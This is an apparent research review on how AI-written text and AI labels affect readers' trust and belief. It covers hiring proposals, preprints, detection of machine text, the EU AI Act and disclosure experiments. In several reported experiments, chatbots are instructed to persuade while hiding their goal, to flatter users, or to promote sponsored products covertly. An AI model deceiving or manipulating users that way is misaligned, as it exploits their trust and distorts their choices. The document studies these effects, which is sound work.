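One objection is that people can learn what a cue means now. Maynard points out that they learned to be wary of advertisements during the twentieth century, and participants in Unkelbach's experiments learned within a single session to treat difficult statements as the true ones. According to Kubsch, nearly everyone is quick to take a fluent, confident manner for competence, but the idea that jargon is a mark of good science is learned, and some people have already reversed it. They see an admission of uncertainty as a sign of care and are suspicious of unvarying confidence.

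But relearning requires feedback, and Unkelbach's participants had much better feedback than most readers get. A patient who takes antibiotics for a cold on a chatbot's advice will recover within a week or two, as she would have without them, and may well conclude that the chatbot was right. Maynard expects people to become better calibrated if they keep encountering errors they can recognise and trace to the chatbot, but many errors go unnoticed.

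A reader who learns to ignore polish will stop being misled by it, but she will not be any better at telling true answers from false ones unless she finds another cue.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to track over several years how well polish predicts a text's reliability and how strongly it influences readers. If the influence fell roughly in step with the predictive value, the objection would be right. If readers kept responding to polish long after it stopped predicting reliability, particularly in areas where they seldom discover mistakes, Maynard would be right. Nobody seems to have done this for medical advice, but economists have done something close to it for job applications.

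### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18. Most of the score depended on whether the proposal showed that the worker had read the post and understood the task, and the rest on relevant skills and experience, grammar and tone. Workers who just pasted an old proposal got no credit for tailoring.

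Before ChatGPT's release, workers typically spent less than two minutes on an application, but the longer they spent, the higher their proposal tended to score, even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications by the same person. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to prefer higher-scoring proposals, because each extra point went with a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the chance that a hired worker would finish the job and receive a five-star rating.

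In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals with one click. By 2024, proposals from the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer now scored lower. The score no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well. Employers still preferred high-scoring proposals, but a score one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15 to them.

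So employers had adjusted in the right direction, but perhaps not far enough, since they still gave some weight to a score that had apparently stopped predicting good work. This is uncertain because the later figures on completed jobs come from only 1,659 hires, and employers may like tailored proposals for other reasons.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at how employers adjusted, using 5.8 million applications on the same website from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and being contacted by the employer weakened by 52%, and the link with being offered the job disappeared.

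The change was visible within a month. Few employers on the website hire repeatedly, so most can't have learned from a series of disappointing workers. They may have noticed that almost everyone was suddenly sending tailored letters, or heard about ChatGPT. The link weakened by 51% among employers who had recently hired someone and by 28.5% among those who had not. Cui and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the experienced employers knowing better what applications used to look like.

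Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they also gave less credit for tailoring in letters written without it. The link between tailoring and being contacted fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Some of the others may have been written with ChatGPT, but people who tailored their letters by hand probably lost credit too.

Employers instead gave workers' reputations 22% more weight when deciding whom to contact, which favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, but who gets hired could still have changed. Galdin and Silbert estimated this by simulating a market in which written proposals carry no information. In their simulation, the most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs than before and the least able fifth got 14% more.

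These studies are the best evidence that readers can quickly relearn a cue outside the laboratory. But the cue was tailoring, not good prose. Galdin and Silbert found that even before ChatGPT, workers got no significant benefit from the general qualities scored in the study, which included grammar and a professional tone. Workers could send the same polished proposal to everyone, so polish had never been much of a sign that they were interested in a particular job. Employers were also well placed to notice the change, because they had written the job post themselves, had dozens of applications to compare and were spending their own money. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cold has only one answer and nothing to compare it with.

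### Complex writing in scientific papers

The evidence from science is more relevant to the technical answer about antibiotics, because it also concerns difficult prose. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. The study estimated from the words in each abstract whether its writers had used a language model, and measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch score, which is based on sentence length and syllables per word. On this scale, the plain answer about antibiotics scores about 80 (easy) and the technical one about −20 (extremely hard).

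As a rough measure of quality, Kusumegi and colleagues checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers apparently written without a language model, but with a lower chance among those apparently written with one, which were also more complex on average. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same pattern.

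In the worked example, polish became almost useless as evidence of competence. Here it seems to have become a bad sign, which would happen if weak researchers were even more likely than strong ones to let a model elaborate their prose. If 95% of competent authors and 99% of incompetent ones produced polished text, for instance, polish would be very slight evidence of incompetence.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-assisted language often disguises weak research. Their data are consistent with this but don't establish it. Authors who chose to use a model may have differed from those who didn't in ways that affected publication, and the detection method can miss heavily edited model text. Publication is also an awkward measure of quality here, because reviewers read the prose as well as the results. Some may have marked papers down for sounding like ChatGPT, in which case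 the reversal would partly reflect a change in how reviewers interpret complex prose. Most readers can't tell whether a paper's authors used a model, so they don't know which of the two relationships applies to it.

The older signal was also unfair to good researchers who grew up speaking another language, because writing well in English is harder for them. After they began using language models, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% more for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of that increase may come from good work that would otherwise have taken longer to write up. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on the writing will turn to an author's name and institution, as employers turned to reputation, and that this would take away part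 of what non-native English speakers have gained.

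## What readers do when a text is labelled as machine-written

Readers who know that a language model wrote a text have a reason to stop treating its polish as evidence of expertise. They may know because they recognise the style or because they see an AI label, a notice that the text is machine-generated. Most people are poor at recognising machine text, so in practice they depend on the label.

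### Whether readers can recognise machine text

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) tested whether 4,600 people could tell if a short self-description was written by a person or a language model. The descriptions were of the kind used in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Some came from websites and the rest from language models that predated ChatGPT. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly between 50% and 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Paying them for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they had been right.

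Participants tended to take grammatical errors, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine, although all three were more common in human writing. They also took the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a person, although these were just as common in machine text. Nonsense and repetition were real clues. A separate group, asked only to flag these, flagged more of both in the machine text, and a simple rule based on their answers identified the source correctly 59% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues then selected machine-written descriptions that matched people's ideas of human writing. Participants judged 66% of these to be human-written, compared with 52% of the descriptions that people had actually written.

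If readers still associate long words with machines, they may suspect the technical answer about antibiotics even when a doctor wrote it.

People who often write with chatbots are much better at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from American newspapers and magazines, and half from a language model given the same titles. Four of the nine never used language models for writing. They recognised 57% of the machine articles but also attributed about half of the human ones to a machine. The other five, who regularly used them for writing, recognised 93% and misjudged only about 4% of the human articles. Over five batches, the majority vote of these five was wrong about one article out of 300, even though the researchers had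 disguised some of the machine text.

The frequent users knew which words the models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The others suspected fancy words in general and anything in a neutral tone. They were nearly as confident as the frequent users, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4.

This shows that some people can learn to recognise machine text, but not how many. Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five people because they resembled the first, who had done extremely well. One of the five recognised only 17% of the articles from OpenAI's o1-pro, which was new at the time, and none of the disguised ones. All the models date from 2024, and a reader who has learned the patterns in one model's writing may have to start again with the next.

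Newer studies of ordinary readers are less encouraging. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of even fairly small models. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which academic peer reviewers did no better than chance at the same task with research abstracts.

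In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised machine text 59% of the time when it was false but only 45% of the time when it was accurate. They may have taken dubious claims as a sign of a machine author. If so, people suspect a machine mainly when they already doubt what they are reading. The many people who find it plausible that antibiotics shorten colds would then have little reason to wonder who wrote an answer that says so.

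### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It also requires publishers to disclose that a text is machine-generated if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the Act's original timetable, both duties apply from August 2026.

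The exception means that readers will see some machine text with a label and some without, and the labels could change how they judge the unlabelled text. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on credibility warnings, which platforms attach to disputed claims. When only some items carry a warning, readers find the others more credible, even if the researchers have explained how the labelling works. If AI labels have the same effect, an unlabelled page may seem more credible because other pages are labelled, whether or not its claims are true.

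### What a label does to credibility

Readers find labelled text slightly less credible. Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 results from 31 studies of news and found a small but statistically significant drop in the credibility of both the source and the message when the label named AI rather than a human as the author. The drop was larger when a person had in fact written the articles, so experiments that put an AI label on human writing may overstate the label's effect on real machine text.

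Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. Participants seem to have assumed that nobody had supervised the machine. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes another study where readers found labelled articles less trustworthy but still considered them accurate and fair. So some of the loss of trust must come from something other than suspected errors.

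The effect of a label may depend on comparison, as the effect of ease of processing does. In an earlier experiment, Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written by either a person or an AI system. Participants trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less only when they thought they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. A label may therefore reduce trust more on a news website, where only some articles carry it, than in a chatbot, where it would apply to every answer.

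Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the person who discloses it. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people consistently placed less trust in someone who admitted to using AI than in someone who didn't (*The transparency dilemma*, 2025). According to a news article from the researchers' university (Ober, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, 2025), students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Adding that the AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had checked it, didn't help.

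Schilke and Reimann think people regard using AI as less legitimate than doing the work unaided. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

Trust fell even further when somebody else revealed the use of AI. Suppose a writer loses twice as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing. If she cares only about being trusted, she does better to say nothing unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. Most readers can't recognise machine text, so some writers will probably take that chance, and the texts whose authors have most to hide will then lack the label.

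In 2026 the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organisation, published a broader meta-analysis of misinformation produced with generative AI, covering pictures and video as well as text. It draws on 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, which summarises the findings, labels lowered perceived credibility modestly on average. The effect varied so much with the label's design, the medium and the context that the panel advises against relying on labels alone. Giving people correct information before they saw the misinformation worked more consistently.

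### What a label does to belief

The best-known test of belief change found that labels made no detectable difference. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans each read a message that a language model had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that the author was an "expert AI model", another that it was a human policy expert, and a third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

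Support rose by 9.74 points on average. With the AI label, the rise was 0.11 points larger than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80, AI minus human). Neither difference is statistically significant. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate participants found the message or whether they would share it. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain these results.

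These intervals do not rule out a modest effect. The AI label could have reduced the average shift by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, or by up to 2.9 points (about 30% of the average shift) compared with a human expert's name. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one.

The experiment also gave the machine some advantages. The label "expert AI model" is more flattering than the usual notice that a text is AI-generated. Gallegos and colleagues had also instructed the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to use evidence and expert endorsements, then corrected its factual errors by hand. Participants who ignored the label were therefore unlikely to be misled by the text. A plainer label may work no better, though. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a notice identifying a chatbot as AI did not reduce persuasion.

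Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied conversations instead of single messages. They had 955 people describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4o, which tried to change their minds with facts and evidence. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and in other beliefs by about 5. There was no significant difference between participants who thought they were talking to an AI system and those who thought they were talking to an "expert".

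The word "expert" only implied a human. In that group, 45% of participants later wrote about the expert in a way that showed they had imagined a person, while 21% suspected an AI system and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result was the same when the researchers left out those who had suspected AI. They conclude that the facts persuaded participants, and that a human who could assemble the same facts would have been equally persuasive.

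Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and got a different result. Their 554 participants had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. All of them debated with a language model that worked from the same instructions, but only some knew it was an AI system. The others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 with a human one, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2).

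Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they thought people would feel less judged by a machine and see it as more neutral. But participants found the supposed human more neutral, and the AI system more threatening to their freedom and self-image.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagreed because people pay more attention to the source when their own health is at stake, and because people had become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. Both explanations are plausible, but so is a selection effect. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, roughly a third of those in the human-label group who would otherwise have qualified. The people who remained may have been unusually trusting, as the researchers acknowledge, and the AI group did not go through the same selection. The excluded participants were similar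 in age, education and initial belief, but nobody measured how gullible they were.

Other research on health messages also suggests that labels can reduce persuasion. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a literature review, describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. So a label may affect a patient reading about antibiotics, even though it had no effect in the policy experiment. If labels do weaken health messages, they will also weaken accurate ones, such as an explanation of why antibiotics don't work on colds.

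### How a text can lose credibility and still persuade

Most of these studies measured either credibility or belief change, so they can't show whether the same people rated a text less credible but were still persuaded by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) comes closer, because it measured both kinds of outcome in 2,610 people who used a sycophantic AI system. A basic AI label did not significantly change how they saw the system. Labels that warned explicitly about sycophancy lowered trust in the system by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed people.

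*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a 2025 study, likewise distinguished people's general trust in AI from their reliance on a particular misleading article. Warning people in advance that AI systems are fallible reduced their general trust but not their reliance on the article, according to Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond "Made with AI"*.

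One explanation is that readers think about chatbots when they rate a chatbot, but think about what they have just read, including the part about killing germs, when they have to say whether antibiotics shorten colds. If they can find nothing wrong with the argument, their low opinion of its author may hardly affect their answer.

A label may also change what readers think of the author's conduct without changing what they think of the claim. If Schilke and Reimann are right about legitimacy, a reader can disapprove of a journalist for using a machine, as she might if the journalist had copied a press release, and still accept the facts.

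The difference may also be partly due to measurement. Suppose a label lowers credibility by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and each point of credibility adds one point of belief change. A message that would have moved readers by 10 points would then move them by 9.7. Gallegos and colleagues planned their experiment to detect a difference of 3 points between the AI and human labels. Because the necessary sample grows with the square of the precision required, detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about a hundred times as many people. The label would therefore reduce both credibility and persuasion, but an experiment of ordinary size would detect only the drop in credibility.

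### Whether labels help readers tell true from false

A plain AI label can't by itself show readers which machine-written texts are true, because true and false ones both carry it. It could help indirectly if it prompted readers to look more closely at the claims. They should then believe false texts less, and true ones at least as much as before.

An online experiment in China tested this prediction with 433 people. The researchers used GPT-4 to write eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a social media platform similar to X. Four were accurate and four repeated false rumours. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that it was AI-generated, and participants rated its credibility from 1 to 5.

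The label had the opposite of the intended effect. It lowered ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised ratings of false ones. The published coefficients imply that false posts gained about 0.7 points, if the larger coefficient is the interaction between label and accuracy, as it appears to be. People with more negative attitudes towards AI marked the accurate posts down further.

The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes false factual claims more believable, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which makes good explanations less believable. A simpler possibility is that the label made people less sure about both accurate and false posts. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that a test group rated above 3.5 and false posts that it rated between 1.5 and 2.5, so ratings that drifted towards the middle of the scale would produce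 the same pattern. Under either explanation, readers became worse at telling true posts from false ones.

It is hard to know how widely this applies. The study used only eight posts, and the researchers deliberately chose false ones that were not very convincing, unlike the claim that antibiotics cure colds. They also think Chinese participants may be more favourable to AI than Western ones. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* points out that most research on labels comes from the United States and Western Europe, so there is little evidence on whether readers in other countries differ again.

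Zhang and colleagues found what looks like the reverse. They had 81 people rate short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). Some summaries contained invented facts, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Without a label, the false summaries averaged 6.3 and the true ones 5.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under a "Made with AI" banner, the false ones averaged 5.0 and the true ones 6.7.

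However, the topics were not evenly distributed. The true summary without a label was always about quantum computing, and so was the false summary with a label. The other summaries in these two conditions were about silk or matcha. If participants found quantum computing harder to believe, their ratings would have been much the same even if the label had no effect. The experiment therefore doesn't offer much support for plain labels, and the Chinese experiment remains the more direct test.

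### Showing the evidence instead of the author

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the plain label with a panel beside the text that shows how many of its claims have been verified, such as five out of five, and lists the sources. With this panel, participants rated the false summaries 3.9 on average and the true ones 8.1, a much larger gap than with the "Made with AI" banner.

In the experiment, the researchers set the display themselves, so it was always right. A real system would have to calculate the score automatically. For a text *T*, their version is

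$$D(T) = (1-P)\,\tanh\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{s} w(s,c)\Big)^{1.2}\right)$$

The program splits the text into claims and searches the web for each one. It weights each website it finds by the site's reputation and by how many of the claim's keywords appear in the search result. A government website has a reputation of 1 and a Reddit post 0.1. A result with half the keywords counts for an eighth as much as one with all of them. The tanh function keeps the total below 1. Finally, the program has the language model answer the same question five times and reduces the score by the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other.

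If four claims each had one perfect source, the total would be 4. The score would then be tanh(0.8), or 0.66, if no pairs of the model's answers conflicted, and 0.60 if a tenth of them did.

The formula adds up the support for all the claims rather than averaging it, so four supported claims get the same score whether or not the text also contains four unsupported ones. The program also matches keywords without checking whether the source supports the claim, so a government page explaining that antibiotics do not cure colds could count as evidence that they do.

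Zhang and colleagues tested the automatic version on 200 answers from a language model, 41 of which another model had judged to be false. Given a random pair of one accurate and one false answer, it scored the accurate one higher only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The web evidence alone did slightly worse than chance (47%), partly because many websites repeat popular misconceptions. The check for contradictions did better by itself (60%), but it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. The calculation took between 17 and 26 seconds per answer on average, which is too slow for an ordinary chatbot conversation.

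The false answer about antibiotics could score well on such a test, because the misconception is common and a model that has learned it may repeat it consistently. Participants followed the display closely when it was right. Nobody has tested how they would respond to a high score beside a false answer, but someone who has learned to rely on the display may be less likely to question the answer than someone who sees only the text.

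## Whether readers stay on guard against a machine with no visible motive

Readers can learn from an AI label what produced a text, but not what anyone hoped to gain from it. People judge human speakers partly by what they stand to gain. They think less of a credit card when the person recommending it earns a bonus, and they find a criminal more convincing when he argues for stronger courts than when he argues for weaker ones. A chatbot has no personal stake of this kind. If people become suspicious only when they can see what a speaker stands to gain, they may fail to discount a chatbot's advice even when a company has chosen what it recommends.

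There is fairly good evidence that people see machines as disinterested. It is less clear that this makes machines more persuasive.

### The machine heuristic

In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described what researchers now call the machine heuristic. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* defines it as a mental shortcut by which people automatically assume that machine-generated content is objective and accurate.

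*When the source is a bot* (2026) reports interviews with people who had looked things up with both Google and Bing-Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. A dozen of them assumed that the chatbot was more objective than people are. One asked, "What do I know compared to it?" The researchers did not see this reasoning when participants judged Google's results. With Google, participants scrolled through the list and decided which pages to use, but one person said it had never occurred to them to open the chatbot's sources. A list of search results shows whether a page belongs to a hospital or a shop, but a chatbot combines the pages into one answer, which makes it easier to forget who owns them.

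Machines also have a reputation for being bad at some things. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* distinguishes a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that they can't make nuanced judgments. *Machine heuristic* (2024) develops a questionnaire that draws on six sets of labels for machines, including "expert" and "fair" but also "rigid" and "superfluous". Someone might therefore trust a chatbot about antibiotics but not about a quarrel with her sister.

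This may be partly why experiments on automated journalism disagree. *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025) reports that readers preferred automated authors in some studies and human authors in others, and that the type of author made little difference in the rest. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) found that people recognised whether a source was human or AI but did not consistently prefer either. The source made a difference only among people who strongly believed in the machine heuristic, and this result came only from an analysis the researchers ran after the fact. So the heuristic describes how some people think, but it doesn't seem to give machines much of an advantage on average.

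### Neither selfish nor kind

Believing that machines are accurate is different from believing that they have no motives. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, studied motives more directly by comparing how consumers respond to offers from AI systems and from people. When an offer was worse than expected, consumers were more likely to accept it, and more satisfied, if it came from an AI system. When an offer was better than expected, they responded more positively if it came from a person.

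A traveller who expects to pay $100 for a hotel room may think a clerk who asks for $130 is taking advantage of her, but a booking program that shows $130 seems only to be reporting the price. If the price is $70, the clerk seems generous and the program does not. Garvey and colleagues explain their results by saying that consumers infer that an AI system lacks selfish intentions when the offer favours the seller and lacks kind ones when it favours the customer. Companies can strengthen the impression of intentions by making the system seem more human, which brings them more credit for good offers and more blame for bad ones.

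In the hotel example, the owner sets the price and keeps the money, no matter who announces the price. The traveller judges the messenger's motives, but the owner's matter more. The claim about chatbots predicts this mistake.

But accepting a price is different from believing a statement, and people believe a speaker partly because they think she is kind. If people think a machine is neither selfish nor kind, they lose both a reason to doubt it and a reason to trust it. In Oktar and colleagues' model of motivated advice, an adviser who cared about nobody's interests, including her own, would choose what to say at random. A lack of motives therefore makes a chatbot believable only to people who also assume that someone built it to give correct answers.

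### Turning to machines out of distrust in people

If people turn to chatbots because chatbots seem neutral, those who distrust other people should be the most likely to turn to them. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on somebody. For each, the students chose one of five guides: an AI system such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest.

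The students chose the adult 35% of the time and the AI system 28% of the time. They preferred the AI system for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who had said beforehand that they had little trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the AI system.

The study's design would tend to produce this result whatever the reason for it, because three of the five options were people, and a student who distrusted all three had only the machines left. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas describe the study as exploratory, and they fitted many statistical models to data from the same 55 students. On average, the students said they trusted adults and peers more than AI, so distrust of people can explain only some of the choices. The study measured whom students would ask, but not whether they would believe the answer.

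### Telling people what the chatbot is for

The most direct test is to tell people what a chatbot has been set up to do and see whether it becomes less persuasive. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr did this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In late July 2026, a week before the European Union's rule on identifying chatbots took effect, they had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot for two to six turns. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to win people over with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal.

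One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the conversation. For the last group, the card also read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Below the warning were the position the chatbot would argue for, some of its instructions, and a disclosure that the instructions told it to hide its goal. The server that ran the chatbot never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot couldn't adapt its arguments to them.

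| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Rise in support for the policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Arguing back in one's head (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Wrote an explicit disagreement in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The three ratings in the table are the statistical model's estimates for someone who began with a neutral view of the policy. The persuasion knowledge score averages participants' answers to three questions about whether they noticed that their partner was trying to influence them and could tell how.

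The AI label made practically no difference to persuasion. After adjusting for people's initial views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate its effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Of the people who saw no label, 98% still said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so the label gave participants little new information.

Revealing the chatbot's purpose reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, or about half, compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). It also raised persuasion knowledge by 0.71 points, while the plain label had no significant effect. Only 79% of the people who saw the full card remembered the disclosure. If the disclosure worked only on those who remembered it, it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

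This fits Friestad and Wright's account, in which people respond differently to a message once they recognise it as a tactic. The evidence that recognition caused the change is weaker, because participants answered the questions about recognition after giving their final opinion. The full card also revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so some people may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot had orders to hide something.

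The experiment partly supports the claim about invisible motives, since people were less persuaded when the chatbot's motive was disclosed. But even without a disclosure, people's persuasion knowledge was above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so many of them realised, at least when asked, that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them. The disclosure may have worked by turning a vague suspicion into a definite one before the conversation began.

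There was also no group that talked to a person. A human canvasser who hid her goal might lose just as much influence when someone exposed it, which would make the problem concealment rather than anything special about machines. The conspiracy experiment by Ballot and colleagues did compare a chatbot with a supposed human, and participants found the supposed human more neutral and more persuasive.

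The estimated effect of the disclosure was negative for all 60 policies, as we would expect if people trusted everything the chatbot wrote a little less. The result doesn't show that they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. They still moved 6.3 points towards a position after reading that the chatbot had been instructed to make them support it. Some of that movement may be reasonable, because an argument can be good even when the speaker has an agenda.

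### Warnings about flattery

Warnings have worked less well against chatbots that flatter their users. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, the experiment mentioned earlier, people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. Some participants saw a banner that warned, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

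Both warnings made the chatbot seem less objective, by 0.11 standard deviations, and made people a little less inclined to use it again. Neither made them feel less understood or cared for. People who saw the warnings were about as sure they had been in the right as people who saw no banner, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings didn't change. People may accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that chatbots flatter them. Or a warning may give people a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more.

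The kind of information in the two warnings may matter too. People who read the policy card learned which way the chatbot would push them, so they knew which way to correct. Those who read the flattery banner learned that the chatbot might agree with them even if they were wrong. Someone who is sure she was right will still take the agreement as deserved. To correct for flattery, she would also have to argue against herself, which is harder than arguing against a campaign for a policy she may never have thought about.

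The policy card was also much harder to overlook than the banner, and it revealed a purpose rather than just a tendency. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some people an equally prominent card that reads, "This chatbot is instructed to tell you that you were right."

The two results may also be closer than they seem. The warnings reduced people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals include reductions of up to about 0.2. The disclosure in the policy experiment reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.34. The comparison is rough at best because the outcomes are so different. The flattery experiment also had no group with an impartial chatbot, so it can't show how much influence the warnings could have removed.

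### Hidden sponsors

Advertising is probably the most familiar hidden motive. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers put advertisements into a chatbot's answers. At least two-thirds of the participants in each group noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Only 35% felt able to tell when a chatbot was showing them an advertisement.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much advertising in AI conversations changes what people choose. In the study, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, were "sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system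 had favoured.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to promote them, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy figures score people who noticed no bias as zero. Changing from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, so people weren't simply deferring to a machine. The difference came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. Even when the chatbot promoted books openly, only 22% of people said they had noticed any bias.

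Warning people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelling those books "Sponsored", lowered the share who chose one by 5.7 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the warning and labels may have helped somewhat. Salvi and colleagues ran the groups with and without the warning in separate studies about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment.

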